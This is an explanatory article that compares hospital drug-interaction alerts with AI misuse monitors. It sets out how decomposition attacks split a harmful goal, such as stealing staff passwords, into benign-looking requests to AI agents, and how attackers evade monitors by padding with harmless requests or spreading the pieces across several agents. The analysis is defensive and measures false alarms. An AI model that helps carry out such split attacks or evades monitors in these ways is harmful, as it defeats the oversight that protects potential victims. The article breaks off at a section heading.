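# Detecting hazards that emerge only from combining individually benign requests

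## Hazards that appear only in combination, and why checking for them raises false alarms

A combination hazard, or compositional hazard, is a danger that arises only when several items are combined. Drug interactions are a familiar example. Many drugs that are safe enough alone do harm when taken with another, so hospitals have for decades used software that checks each new prescription against the patient's other drugs and warns of dangerous pairs. Companies that provide AI models now face a related problem, because a person can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent and then combine the answers. Dangerous combinations are rare in both settings, and a check for something rare tends to raise many more false alarms than true ones.

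Warfarin, the most widely used oral anticoagulant, prevents blood clots. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (cotrimoxazole) is an antibiotic that doctors prescribe for conditions such as urinary tract infections. Each is an ordinary prescription, but together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes two probable routes. The antibiotic inhibits cytochrome P450 2C9, an enzyme that breaks warfarin down, so more warfarin stays in the blood. It also disrupts the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K. The body needs vitamin K for clotting, and warfarin already blocks its activation.

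Estimates of the size of the effect come from observational studies. Fischer and colleagues (2010) used the records of 134,637 patients in Ontario, all aged 66 or over and on warfarin for at least 180 days. They matched 2,151 patients who went to hospital with bleeding in the upper digestive tract to controls of the same age and sex. The patients who bled had nearly four times the odds of having received cotrimoxazole (adjusted odds ratio 3.84, 95% confidence interval 2.33 to 6.33). Amoxicillin, which doctors give for the same kind of infection, showed no significant association with bleeding. This suggests that the infection itself does not explain the result, though a retrospective study cannot rule out confounding. Warfarin carries a bleeding risk of its own, so the combination hazard is only the additional risk when cotrimoxazole is taken with it.

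*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a simulated conversation between a user and an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search and email. The user wants to steal passwords from a company's staff, but does not ask for that at the start. Instead, the user requests a series of small office chores, such as finding public information about the company, drafting a notice to staff, and setting up a new email account. Several of these requests would be unremarkable in any workplace.

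The three Oxford researchers call this a decomposition attack and define it with a little logic. Let h be a harmful goal, and let the user split it into k requests, q₁ to qₖ. The sequence is a decomposition attack when

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i,

where the symbol ⊨ means "accomplishes". In words, the requests together accomplish the harmful goal and no single one does. In the benchmark's harmful conversations k runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. The paper also states the idea as a matter of evidence: given one message alone, the probability of the harmful goal is close to zero, while given the same message and everything before it, the probability approaches one.

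Read literally, the definition includes attacks in which a single request does some harm, because that request can still fall well short of the whole goal. In the password example, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25, but the theft is complete only at message 68. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which introduces the DecompBench benchmark, is stricter. It requires that no subtask be a harmful instruction in isolation and that completing all the subtasks achieve the original harmful task. Only attacks that meet this stricter condition are pure combination hazards. Attacks that meet only the looser definition should be easier to catch, since a single request may expose the rest of the attack.

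### Accidents and attacks

A doctor who prescribes cotrimoxazole to a patient on warfarin creates a risk of bleeding by accident, and the risk is fairly predictable. The drugs do not change in response to being checked, so a rule that caught the pair last year will catch it this year. The doctor also has every reason to welcome a correct warning.

In a decomposition attack, the attacker picks pieces that each pass inspection and can change them after a failure. Pramod and colleagues describe some ways to disguise such an attack. The attacker can insert unrelated, harmless requests between the pieces; in the harder version of their benchmark, each gap between harmful steps has a 50% chance of containing one. The attacker can also give each piece to a different AI agent, so that no single agent's record contains the whole attack. The researchers acknowledge that a good score on their benchmark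 suggests a monitor will catch unintentional policy violations, but doesn't show how well it would catch someone trying to evade it.

Someone with no bad intention may ask an AI a series of questions whose answers add up to something dangerous or, presumably far more often, to something that only looks dangerous. When OpenAI described the safety of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it singled out severe cases in which the risk comes from the wider context rather than from any explicit request. That description applies equally to careless and malicious users.

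### How many combinations there are

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A patient on 10 drugs has 45 pairs and 120 triples to check. A set of 1,000 requests, which one busy account might send in a few weeks, contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If the dangerous combination has seven members, the median in the Oxford benchmark, there are roughly 1.9 × 10¹⁷ candidates, too many to inspect one at a time.

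Hospital software keeps the number of comparisons manageable by checking only new drugs against those already on the record. When a doctor adds a tenth drug, the program needs nine comparisons. It also works almost entirely with pairs. Even counting only pairs, DrugBank, the database used in the study *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients*, contains over 1.3 million known interactions.

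Some hazards appear only when three items are combined. Doctors call the combination of a renin-angiotensin system inhibitor (a blood pressure drug), a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen a "triple whammy". In a Japanese claims database, patients on all three suffered acute kidney injury at about twice the rate of patients on the first two alone (rate ratio 2.08), according to *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*. The absolute numbers were small, 54 cases among 41,904 patients, and the comparison does not show that every pair within the trio is harmless. Still, a program that checks only pairs will warn about the trio only if its list includes one of those pairs.

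Checking more pairs also produces more false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless pairs, and its errors are independent. About 4% of patients on 10 harmless drugs would then trigger at least one false alarm. The same check, run on every pair among 1,000 harmless requests, would produce about 500 false alarms.

### How an alert and a monitor work

When a doctor enters a prescription, drug-interaction software pairs the new drug with each drug on the patient's active medication list and looks up each pair in a list of interaction rules. If a rule matches, a warning may interrupt the doctor. As Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the warning describes the interaction and its possible consequences, and often recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping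 one of the drugs. The doctor then either cancels the order or overrides the alert and proceeds with the order unchanged. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied overrides at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the list held about 5,000 rules. Doctors there had to give a reason for overriding a serious alert, such as "will monitor as recommended". Warfarin with cotrimoxazole was among the ten most common classes of interaction in the researchers' sample of overrides.

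Looking up an interaction is simple, but deciding which drugs count as taken "together" is harder. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that a crude rule produces many false alarms. At the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, the software searched seven days either side of each prescription and raised an alert if two interacting drugs fell within that window, even when the patient never took both at once. Nearly half of the 38,409 most serious alerts over two years involved a newer anticoagulant and another anticoagulant, very often because the doctor was replacing one with the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found that the patient was actually receiving both drugs in 88 of them, or 1.1%.

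A shorter window would have removed many of those alarms but would not suit every pair of drugs. The antibiotic rifampin speeds up the breakdown of warfarin, and Vega and colleagues note that warfarin's effect can take four weeks or longer to settle after the patient stops rifampin. Even seven days is too short for that pair. The Leuven researchers recommend a separate interval for each interaction. They also want the software to use facts about the patient, such as heart readings, which basic systems ignore. The review *Advancing drug-drug interactions research* criticizes rule-based systems in general on similar grounds.

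An AI monitor is a separate system, often a smaller AI model, that reads the traffic to and from the main model. It normally has no list of forbidden pairs. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which part of the conversation it receives, at which messages it gives a judgement, and how it scores suspicion. In their tests, most monitors returned a score from 1 to 10. The operator sets a threshold, and the first message whose score reaches it triggers a flag. In deployment, the system would then block the conversation. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more innocent users.

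A monitor that receives one message at a time is poorly suited to catching a decomposition attack, because the attacker has chosen pieces that pass individually. Giving it the whole conversation so far can help, but not when the pieces are in separate conversations. The monitor must also reread the earlier messages at every step, so the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Providers have started to look for hazards across conversations too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations, and for GPT-6 Astra, in September, OpenAI reported better handling of context from other conversations. This raises the Leuven problem in another form, since someone has to decide how many past messages, sessions or accounts belong together.

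### Why most alarms are false

Three measures describe how well such a check performs. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the check catches. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. The positive predictive value, which matters most to whoever has to act on a flag, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It depends on the other two measures and on how common harmful cases are.

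Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

There are about 111 false alarms for each true one, and the positive predictive value is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. More generally, if p is the share of harmful conversations, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

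positive predictive value = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is very small, better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught every harmful conversation would still raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% helps far more, reducing the ratio to about 11 to 1. For half of all flags to be right, the monitor could flag only about one benign conversation in 11,000.

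A rate of 1 in 10,000 is close to OpenAI's forecast for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which was that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. That forecast covers the model's answers in a single category of harm, so it is only a rough guide to how rare violations can be, and split tasks may well be rarer.

The problem is hard to see in benchmarks, because their designers need plenty of harmful examples. The main decomposition set from Oxford has 582 harmful conversations and 583 benign ones. On that mixture, about 99% of the flags raised by the monitor in the table would be correct. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid summary scores that depend on the mixture and instead report how much misuse each monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of benign conversations. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a 10% false alarm rate would be very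 high in deployment. With the other figures in the example unchanged, it would produce more than 1,100 false alarms for each true one.

A flag is still useful. In the example, it raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.9%, nearly ninetyfold, which may be enough to justify a second check. If that check had the same recall and false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because an innocent conversation that triggers one monitor will probably trigger another.

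### Who receives the alarm

An alarm can go to the person who made the request, to an automatic rule, or to a reviewer at the provider (in a hospital, typically a pharmacist). False alarms cause different problems in each case.

Drug alerts go first to the doctor making the request, who knows the patient and can often dismiss a false alarm in seconds, though the time adds up. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government health agency, describes how busy clinicians become desensitised to safety alerts. Most alerts have no clinical consequence, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them, but they then come to ignore the critical ones as well. Alerting the requester is a bigger problem in a deliberate attack on an AI model, because the requester is the attacker and the warning reveals which piece of the attack to rewrite.

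An automatic rule does not require anyone to review flagged requests, but its false alarms affect innocent users. The rule may block a request or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison recorded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a fallback for flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology, and that users could see when this happened. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic at first planned to limit the model's help without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and made that safeguard visible too.

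If there are enough reviewers, they can weigh context that a list or threshold misses. At Leuven, pharmacists examined 14,320 overridden alerts and judged that 453, or 3.2%, called for advice to the doctor, who accepted it in about four cases out of five. The whole service took half of one full-time post. The million conversations in the table would produce 10,089 flags. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find 90 harmful conversations.

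## How often doctors override drug-interaction alerts, and what the alerts achieve

Doctors override most of the drug-interaction alerts they receive. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled published override rates in a preprint review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, and found an average of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The review includes 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%.

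The second average lies outside the confidence interval of the first. Override rates in the individual studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues found range from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average depends heavily on which studies it includes. This variation can explain the gap between the two averages, and it also means that neither is much use for predicting the rate at a particular hospital.

### Why the rates differ

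Some of the variation in override rates comes from the mix of alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorts its prescription warnings, on matters such as dose and quantity, into three levels. Mandatory warnings stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, middle-level warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0%. Across all three levels, 67% of the 123,914 warnings failed to stop the prescription. Without the reminders, that figure would drop to 44%, even if doctors made the same decisions.

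In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), Isaac and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for warnings about severe interactions also varied by combination of drug classes, from 2.2% to 43.1%.

Override rates also vary by setting and by who receives the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, list one academic hospital where doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York City, where physicians accepted 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners 0.9%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic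 research* (2026) reports a 98% override rate for 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds in a single year, and pharmacists saw the largest share of them. A pharmacist who checks an order after the doctor has placed it may well see a warning the doctor has already considered.

Clinicians accepted about 40% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011 at the Harvard-affiliated practices that Slight and colleagues studied. The network had spent years removing false alarms from its list. The count excludes the most dangerous drug pairs, for which the software made the doctor stop one of the drugs, and the minor ones, for which it showed a notice without interrupting.

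### When an override is the right decision

An override shows only that the doctor left the order unchanged. The warning may have been wrong, as many were at Leuven, or the doctor may have acted on it in another way, such as by ordering a blood test. Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009) surveyed clinicians who prescribed electronically, and 63% said that in the previous month they had responded to an alert by doing something other than stopping or changing the prescription. An override rate counts all such responses as rejections. Of the same clinicians, 58% complained of warnings triggered by drugs the patient had stopped taking, and 46% complained of warnings about combinations that were appropriate.

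Slight and colleagues individually reviewed 496 of the 14,966 overrides at the Harvard-affiliated practices to find out how many were mistakes. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts. A physician and a pharmacist screened the drug pairs against several reference lists. They counted an override as inappropriate if the pair put the patient at risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous heart rhythm, or made one of the drugs less effective. By that standard, 338 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate.

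That percentage describes the heaviest overriders, a small minority of the network's 1,718 prescribers. Someone who dismisses nearly every alert will dismiss more good ones than a selective colleague, so the share of appropriate overrides across the whole network was probably higher.

However, an override could be classed as appropriate even if the clinician didn't follow through on a promise to monitor the patient. The most common reason clinicians gave for an override was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (16.9%) and a statement that the patient had already tolerated the combination (15.7%). When the researchers checked patients' records, they found that only 43 (35.5%) of the 121 appropriate overrides with a promise to monitor led to the monitoring. The deadlines were lenient. For warfarin, the researchers allowed three weeks for a test of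 how quickly the blood clots, which is longer than most courses of an antibiotic such as cotrimoxazole.

Across all types of reason, clinicians did what their decision required in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. Those 214 make up 43% of the original 496. Senior staff physicians followed through less often than everyone else in the sample, in 47% of cases against 75%. Slight and colleagues suspect that some clinicians picked a reason at random to get past the screen. But in 70 of the 80 cases where the clinician chose "other" and wrote nothing, the notes contained a possible justification.

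Other researchers have produced very different figures. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall. For drug-interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 84% in the review's table of individual results, although its abstract gives an upper limit of 95%. The common reasons for overriding interaction alerts were similar to those at the Harvard-affiliated practices, but also included "clinically irrelevant" and the judgement that the benefit outweighed the risk.

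Some of that range reflects the choice of cases. The 0% comes from an intensive care study of overrides in which the prescriber had dismissed the warning as inaccurate, so the sample isn't typical. The reviewers' criteria seem to matter as much. In one outpatient study in the table, reviewers judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68.2% in the study by Slight and colleagues. The two studies probably draw on the same alerts, since they cover the same three years, have the same override rate of 60.2%, and share several researchers.

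Reviewers within a single study usually agree with one another. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. This shows that two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but it doesn't show which criteria are right.

The distinction between appropriate and inappropriate overrides does seem to reflect a real difference in risk to patients. In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, summarised by Poly and colleagues, 11.4 actual or potential adverse drug events followed every 100 inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, compared with 2.0 for every 100 appropriate ones. The rates would presumably be lower elsewhere, because intensive care patients are unusually fragile. Even in this study, most inappropriate overrides were not followed by such an event, which may be partly why doctors keep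 making them.

### Habit or judgement

Many people attribute high override rates to alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes overriding as a habit that false positives create. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires a way to distinguish doctors who override alerts out of fatigue from those who override them after careful judgment.

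The override rate doesn't measure whether doctors accept the important alerts. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts are important. A doctor who accepts exactly those 10 and a doctor who accepts 10 at random both have an override rate of 90%, but the second will miss nine of the important alerts on average.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. They found one definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

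Ray and colleagues propose instead measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on doctors' attention. If the discerning doctor above went from accepting all 10 important alerts to accepting five, and still overrode all the others, the override rate would rise only from 90% to 95%, but the doctor would miss half of the important alerts. The proposed measure would detect this change. It still needs validation, and using it would be laborious because someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate.

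The same researchers suggest a rougher check. Doctors who have stopped reading alerts should override every type at a similar rate, while doctors who still read them should override some types more often than others. Isaac and colleagues found a range from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the drugs, which suggests that doctors had not stopped reading alerts altogether, although they could still have tired of particular ones.

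Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations, often treated as one, for why clinicians override alerts. The first is overload, where clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The second is desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Their data covered three and a half years and included about 326,000 drug-interaction and allergy alerts and 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and screening.

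Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). Acceptance did not detectably vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had per year. For repeated drug alerts, the estimate also suggested lower acceptance but was inconclusive (0.84, 0.68 to 1.03). Clinicians accepted so few drug alerts to begin with that the rate could not fall much further.

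Ignoring a repeated alert can be reasonable, which makes these results hard to interpret. Nearly a third of the drug alerts that a typical clinician received were repeats. When clinicians had overridden the first alert, they overrode 99.9% of the later ones. They might do this because they are worn down by alerts, or because they weighed the risk once and have learned nothing new since. Isaac and colleagues similarly found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were far lower if the patient had already received the drug (odds ratio 0.03). At that ratio, if clinicians accepted 20% of alerts about drugs that were new to the patient, they would accept fewer than 1% of alerts about drugs the patient had already received.

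A patient's past tolerance of a drug combination is a fair reason to dismiss a warning, provided that the patient has taken both drugs together for long enough. Slight and colleagues found that the patient had done so in about four out of five of the overrides that gave this reason.

A better test of desensitisation is to follow a new alert from its first day. Ancker and colleagues did this for six new reminders that had enough data. If repetition makes clinicians less responsive, acceptance should start high and then decline. Only one reminder showed that pattern, and it concerned flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom would have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before falling, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. The test was small, with only 46 clinicians, and none of the reminders was a drug alert.

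There is some evidence on the other side. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a review of warfarin interaction alerts in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The warfarin finding is closer to the harm people fear from alert fatigue, because it concerns bad decisions rather than overrides in general. It fits overload better than gradual desensitisation, since the distracting alerts appeared alongside the important one.

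A fall in the override rate after a hospital removes useless alerts doesn't by itself show that staff are paying more attention to the rest. In one cited study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without paying any more attention to them. Removing the alerts still saves the pharmacists time, which may be reason enough to do it.

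Computer records do not show whether a doctor read an alert before dismissing it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites about what happens when an alert appears. Some described failing to notice alerts at all. Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, often without feeling fatigued. Alerts that took effort to interpret did tire them, and this effort eventually led some to dismiss such alerts by reflex.

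The interviews lend some support to both explanations. Several doctors described becoming complacent after seeing an alert many times. Some paid more attention after making an error, then slipped back. They rarely blamed the number of alerts alone, but they objected to it when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once. They also mentioned influences that counting alerts would not reveal, such as watching colleagues click through warnings, or assuming that someone else would deal with an alert sent to the whole team. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times are not sufficient measures of fatigue and recommend asking clinicians as well. Self-reports are also incomplete, because doctors cannot describe alerts they never noticed.

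The case against useless alerts is therefore stronger than the case against repetition itself. Doctors respond less when many of their alerts contain no new information, and much of that is sensible. Researchers still largely haven't measured how often it leads doctors to ignore a warning that matters.

### Effects on patients

Hospitals install these alerts to prevent harm, but few researchers have checked whether the alerts do so. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues looked at clinical outcomes.

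In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for randomised trials and prospective cohort studies published from 1990 through 2024 that compared interaction-checking software with similar care without it. They found eight studies, with 43,413 patients in total. Seven were randomised trials, and five of those randomised groups rather than individual patients.

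| Outcome | Odds ratio, alerts against no alerts | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 | 0.05 |
| Harm from a targeted interaction | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 | 0.078 |

The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing, and the lower end of the interval is only just above no effect. For the harms the alerts were meant to prevent, the interval runs from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase, so the trials do not show whether alerts reduce those harms.

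Deaths were very rare, at about 14 per 10,000 patients with alerts and 7 per 10,000 without. The difference is compatible with chance, so it does not show that alerts increase deaths. One study found that patients in the alert group left hospital three hours sooner, a difference Holbrook and colleagues describe as possibly irrelevant.

Alerts could change prescriptions without measurably reducing harm for two reasons. Most patients who take an interacting pair are not harmed by it, so most changed prescriptions prevent no harm. Doctors who received no alerts, and presumably their patients' pharmacists, also knew the most notorious pairs.

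The trials may also have been too small to detect a benefit. Suppose that 1% of patients suffer a harm that the alerts are meant to prevent, and that alerts cut this by 14%, roughly the pooled estimate. A trial that randomised individual patients would need nearly 150,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one that randomised whole clinics or wards would need more. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but nobody has demonstrated one after 35 years of research and near-universal adoption.

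### Alerts per harm prevented

A panel of experts can estimate effects too small for trials to detect, though with less authority. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) analysed 279,476 prescriptions that triggered alerts in Massachusetts in the first half of 2006, written by 2,321 clinicians using the same electronic system. According to Drug Store News' *Fewer e-prescribing alerts could save lives* (2009), a panel of four physicians and three pharmacists assessed a sample of 100 common interaction alerts. For each, they estimated how likely the interaction was to injure the patient and how serious the injury would be. The researchers then used these judgements to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had overridden the alerts they accepted.

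Their central estimate was that the alerts prevented 402 adverse drug events (interquartile range 133 to 846). Dividing the number of alerted prescriptions by each of these figures gives the number of alerts per event prevented.

| Event | Estimated number prevented (interquartile range) | Alerted prescriptions per event prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Any adverse drug event | 402 (133–846) | 695 |
| Minor event | 228 (85–409) | 1,226 |
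| Significant event | 125 (34–307) | 2,236 |
| Potentially serious event | 49 (14–130) | 5,704 |
| Hospital admission | 39 (14–100) | 7,166 |
| Death | 3 (2–13) | 93,159 |

Weingart and colleagues give a lower figure of 331 alerts for each adverse event prevented, which does not follow from their central estimate. They may have used the optimistic end of the interquartile range, since dividing the alerted prescriptions by 846 prevented events gives 330. Or they may have counted fewer alerts. Drug Store News reports that they excluded redundant alerts, and a total of about 133,000 would also give 331. If all the alerted prescriptions are counted, the interquartile range is about 330 to 2,100 alerts per event prevented, and most of the events were minor.

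Clinicians overrode about 91% of the alerts and accepted the remaining 25,000 or so. The central estimate is that about one in 63 accepted alerts prevented an adverse event.

Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each one takes. At ten seconds each, the 695 alerts needed to prevent one event take nearly two hours of clinicians' time. Weingart and colleagues estimated that the alerts saved $402,619 in medical costs, or about $1.44 for each alerted prescription. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $1.44 pays for about 35 seconds. The trade-off looks acceptable if the panel was right, but if the panel overestimated the danger of common interactions, it also overestimated the benefit. The estimate also doesn't account for any important warnings that doctors missed because of all the others.

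About 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the adverse events prevented and 78% of the savings. If that means 10% of the alerts that clinicians saw, those alerts prevented one event for every 116 alerts, and the rest prevented one for every 1,560 or so. Weingart and colleagues concluded that electronic prescribing systems should suppress the low-value alerts.

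## Severity tiers and hard stops tested in hospitals

Weingart and colleagues estimated that a tenth of the alerts prevent most of the harm, which would give hospitals good reason to treat those alerts differently. Many hospitals sort alerts into severity tiers. Alerts in the same tier share a level of danger and appear on the screen in the same way. In the top tier, the software may impose a hard stop, an alert that the person placing the order cannot dismiss on the spot.

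Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service from February 2004 to February 2005. Only one hospital displayed its alerts in tiers. The researchers examined the logs of 71,350 alerts for adult inpatients, 31,876 of them from the tiered hospital.

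*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006), an earlier thesis by the lead researcher, describes the tiers and identifies the tiered hospital as Massachusetts General and the untiered one as Brigham and Women's, both in Boston. The top tier holds pairs that doctors should never give together, such as sildenafil (Viagra) with the nitrates that treat heart pain. The button for continuing the order stays inactive until the doctor agrees to stop the other drug. In the middle tier, which includes warfarin with cotrimoxazole, the doctor can keep both drugs but has to give a reason. Bottom-tier alerts appear as a line of text on the prescribing screen and need no response. On the wards at Brigham and Women's, every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them by typing a reason.

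Doctors at the hospital that tiered its alerts by severity accepted 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not. For alerts in the next tier down, the acceptance rates were 29% and 10%.

The hard stop guaranteed the 100%, because doctors could not proceed without dropping one of the drugs, whether or not that was good for the patient. The 34% is more informative because it shows how often doctors followed the same class of warning when they had a choice. They overrode about two in three warnings about drugs that a committee of their own colleagues thought nobody should combine.

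The middle tier is a fairer test, since doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. A 2007 conference slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, which gives the lower figure as 11%, attributes the difference to reduced alert fatigue, because the tiered hospital interrupted its doctors less often. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign hospitals or doctors to the two designs. The hospitals had different staff, patients and ordering software, any of which could explain part of the gap.

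Hard stops were very rare in this network. Paterno's thesis also covers 31 outpatient practices that used the tiers, where 1,510 clinicians received 16,603 interaction alerts in a year:

| Tier | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (hard stop) | 73 | 0.4% | 100%, by design |
| Middle (reason required) | 3,770 | 22.7% | 46% |
| Bottom (text only) | 12,760 | 76.9% | not measured |

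At that rate, a clinician would meet a hard stop about once in 20 years. More than three-quarters of the alerts did not interrupt anyone. It is unknown whether the text-only notices changed any prescriptions, and other research does little to settle the question. In the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, every study of passive alerts had positive results, but none was a randomised trial.

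### Two randomised trials in Philadelphia

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran two trials of stronger alerts, separately from tiering, and randomised which clinicians would see them. Both trials took place at two of the university's hospitals and concerned drugs that interact with warfarin.

The milder intervention required doctors to respond to the alert. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, using orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. The customised alert asked for a "reason for override", according to the registry entry reproduced as Veeva's *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*. The control group saw the passive message that came with the commercial ordering software. Doctors dropped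 the order after 25% of the customised alerts and 28% of the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The compulsory reason is therefore less likely to explain the middle tier's better results in Boston, particularly as doctors on the untiered wards had to give reasons too.

The other trial, reported in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010), tested something close to a hard stop on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic cotrimoxazole. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new alert or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the alert message, which told doctors that the combination was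 "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

A doctor could get past the block by telephoning the pharmacy or by entering on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Doctors used the on-screen exception for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician went 10 minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 equivalent orders in the control group (13.5%). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the hard stop (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

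The effect was large, although the 10-minute measure probably misclassified some responses in both groups. A pharmacist's call that changed a prescription an hour later would not count as a success for the control group. In the hard-stop group, 78 of the 83 reorders were for warfarin, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, an interview with Strom. According to the message, a warfarin order would go through once the doctor stopped the antibiotic, so some of those reorders may have come from doctors who had stopped it.

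The response was best in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. A block that doctors can bypass may therefore become less effective as they get used to it, which is also said of ordinary alerts.

### Whether the delays harmed anyone

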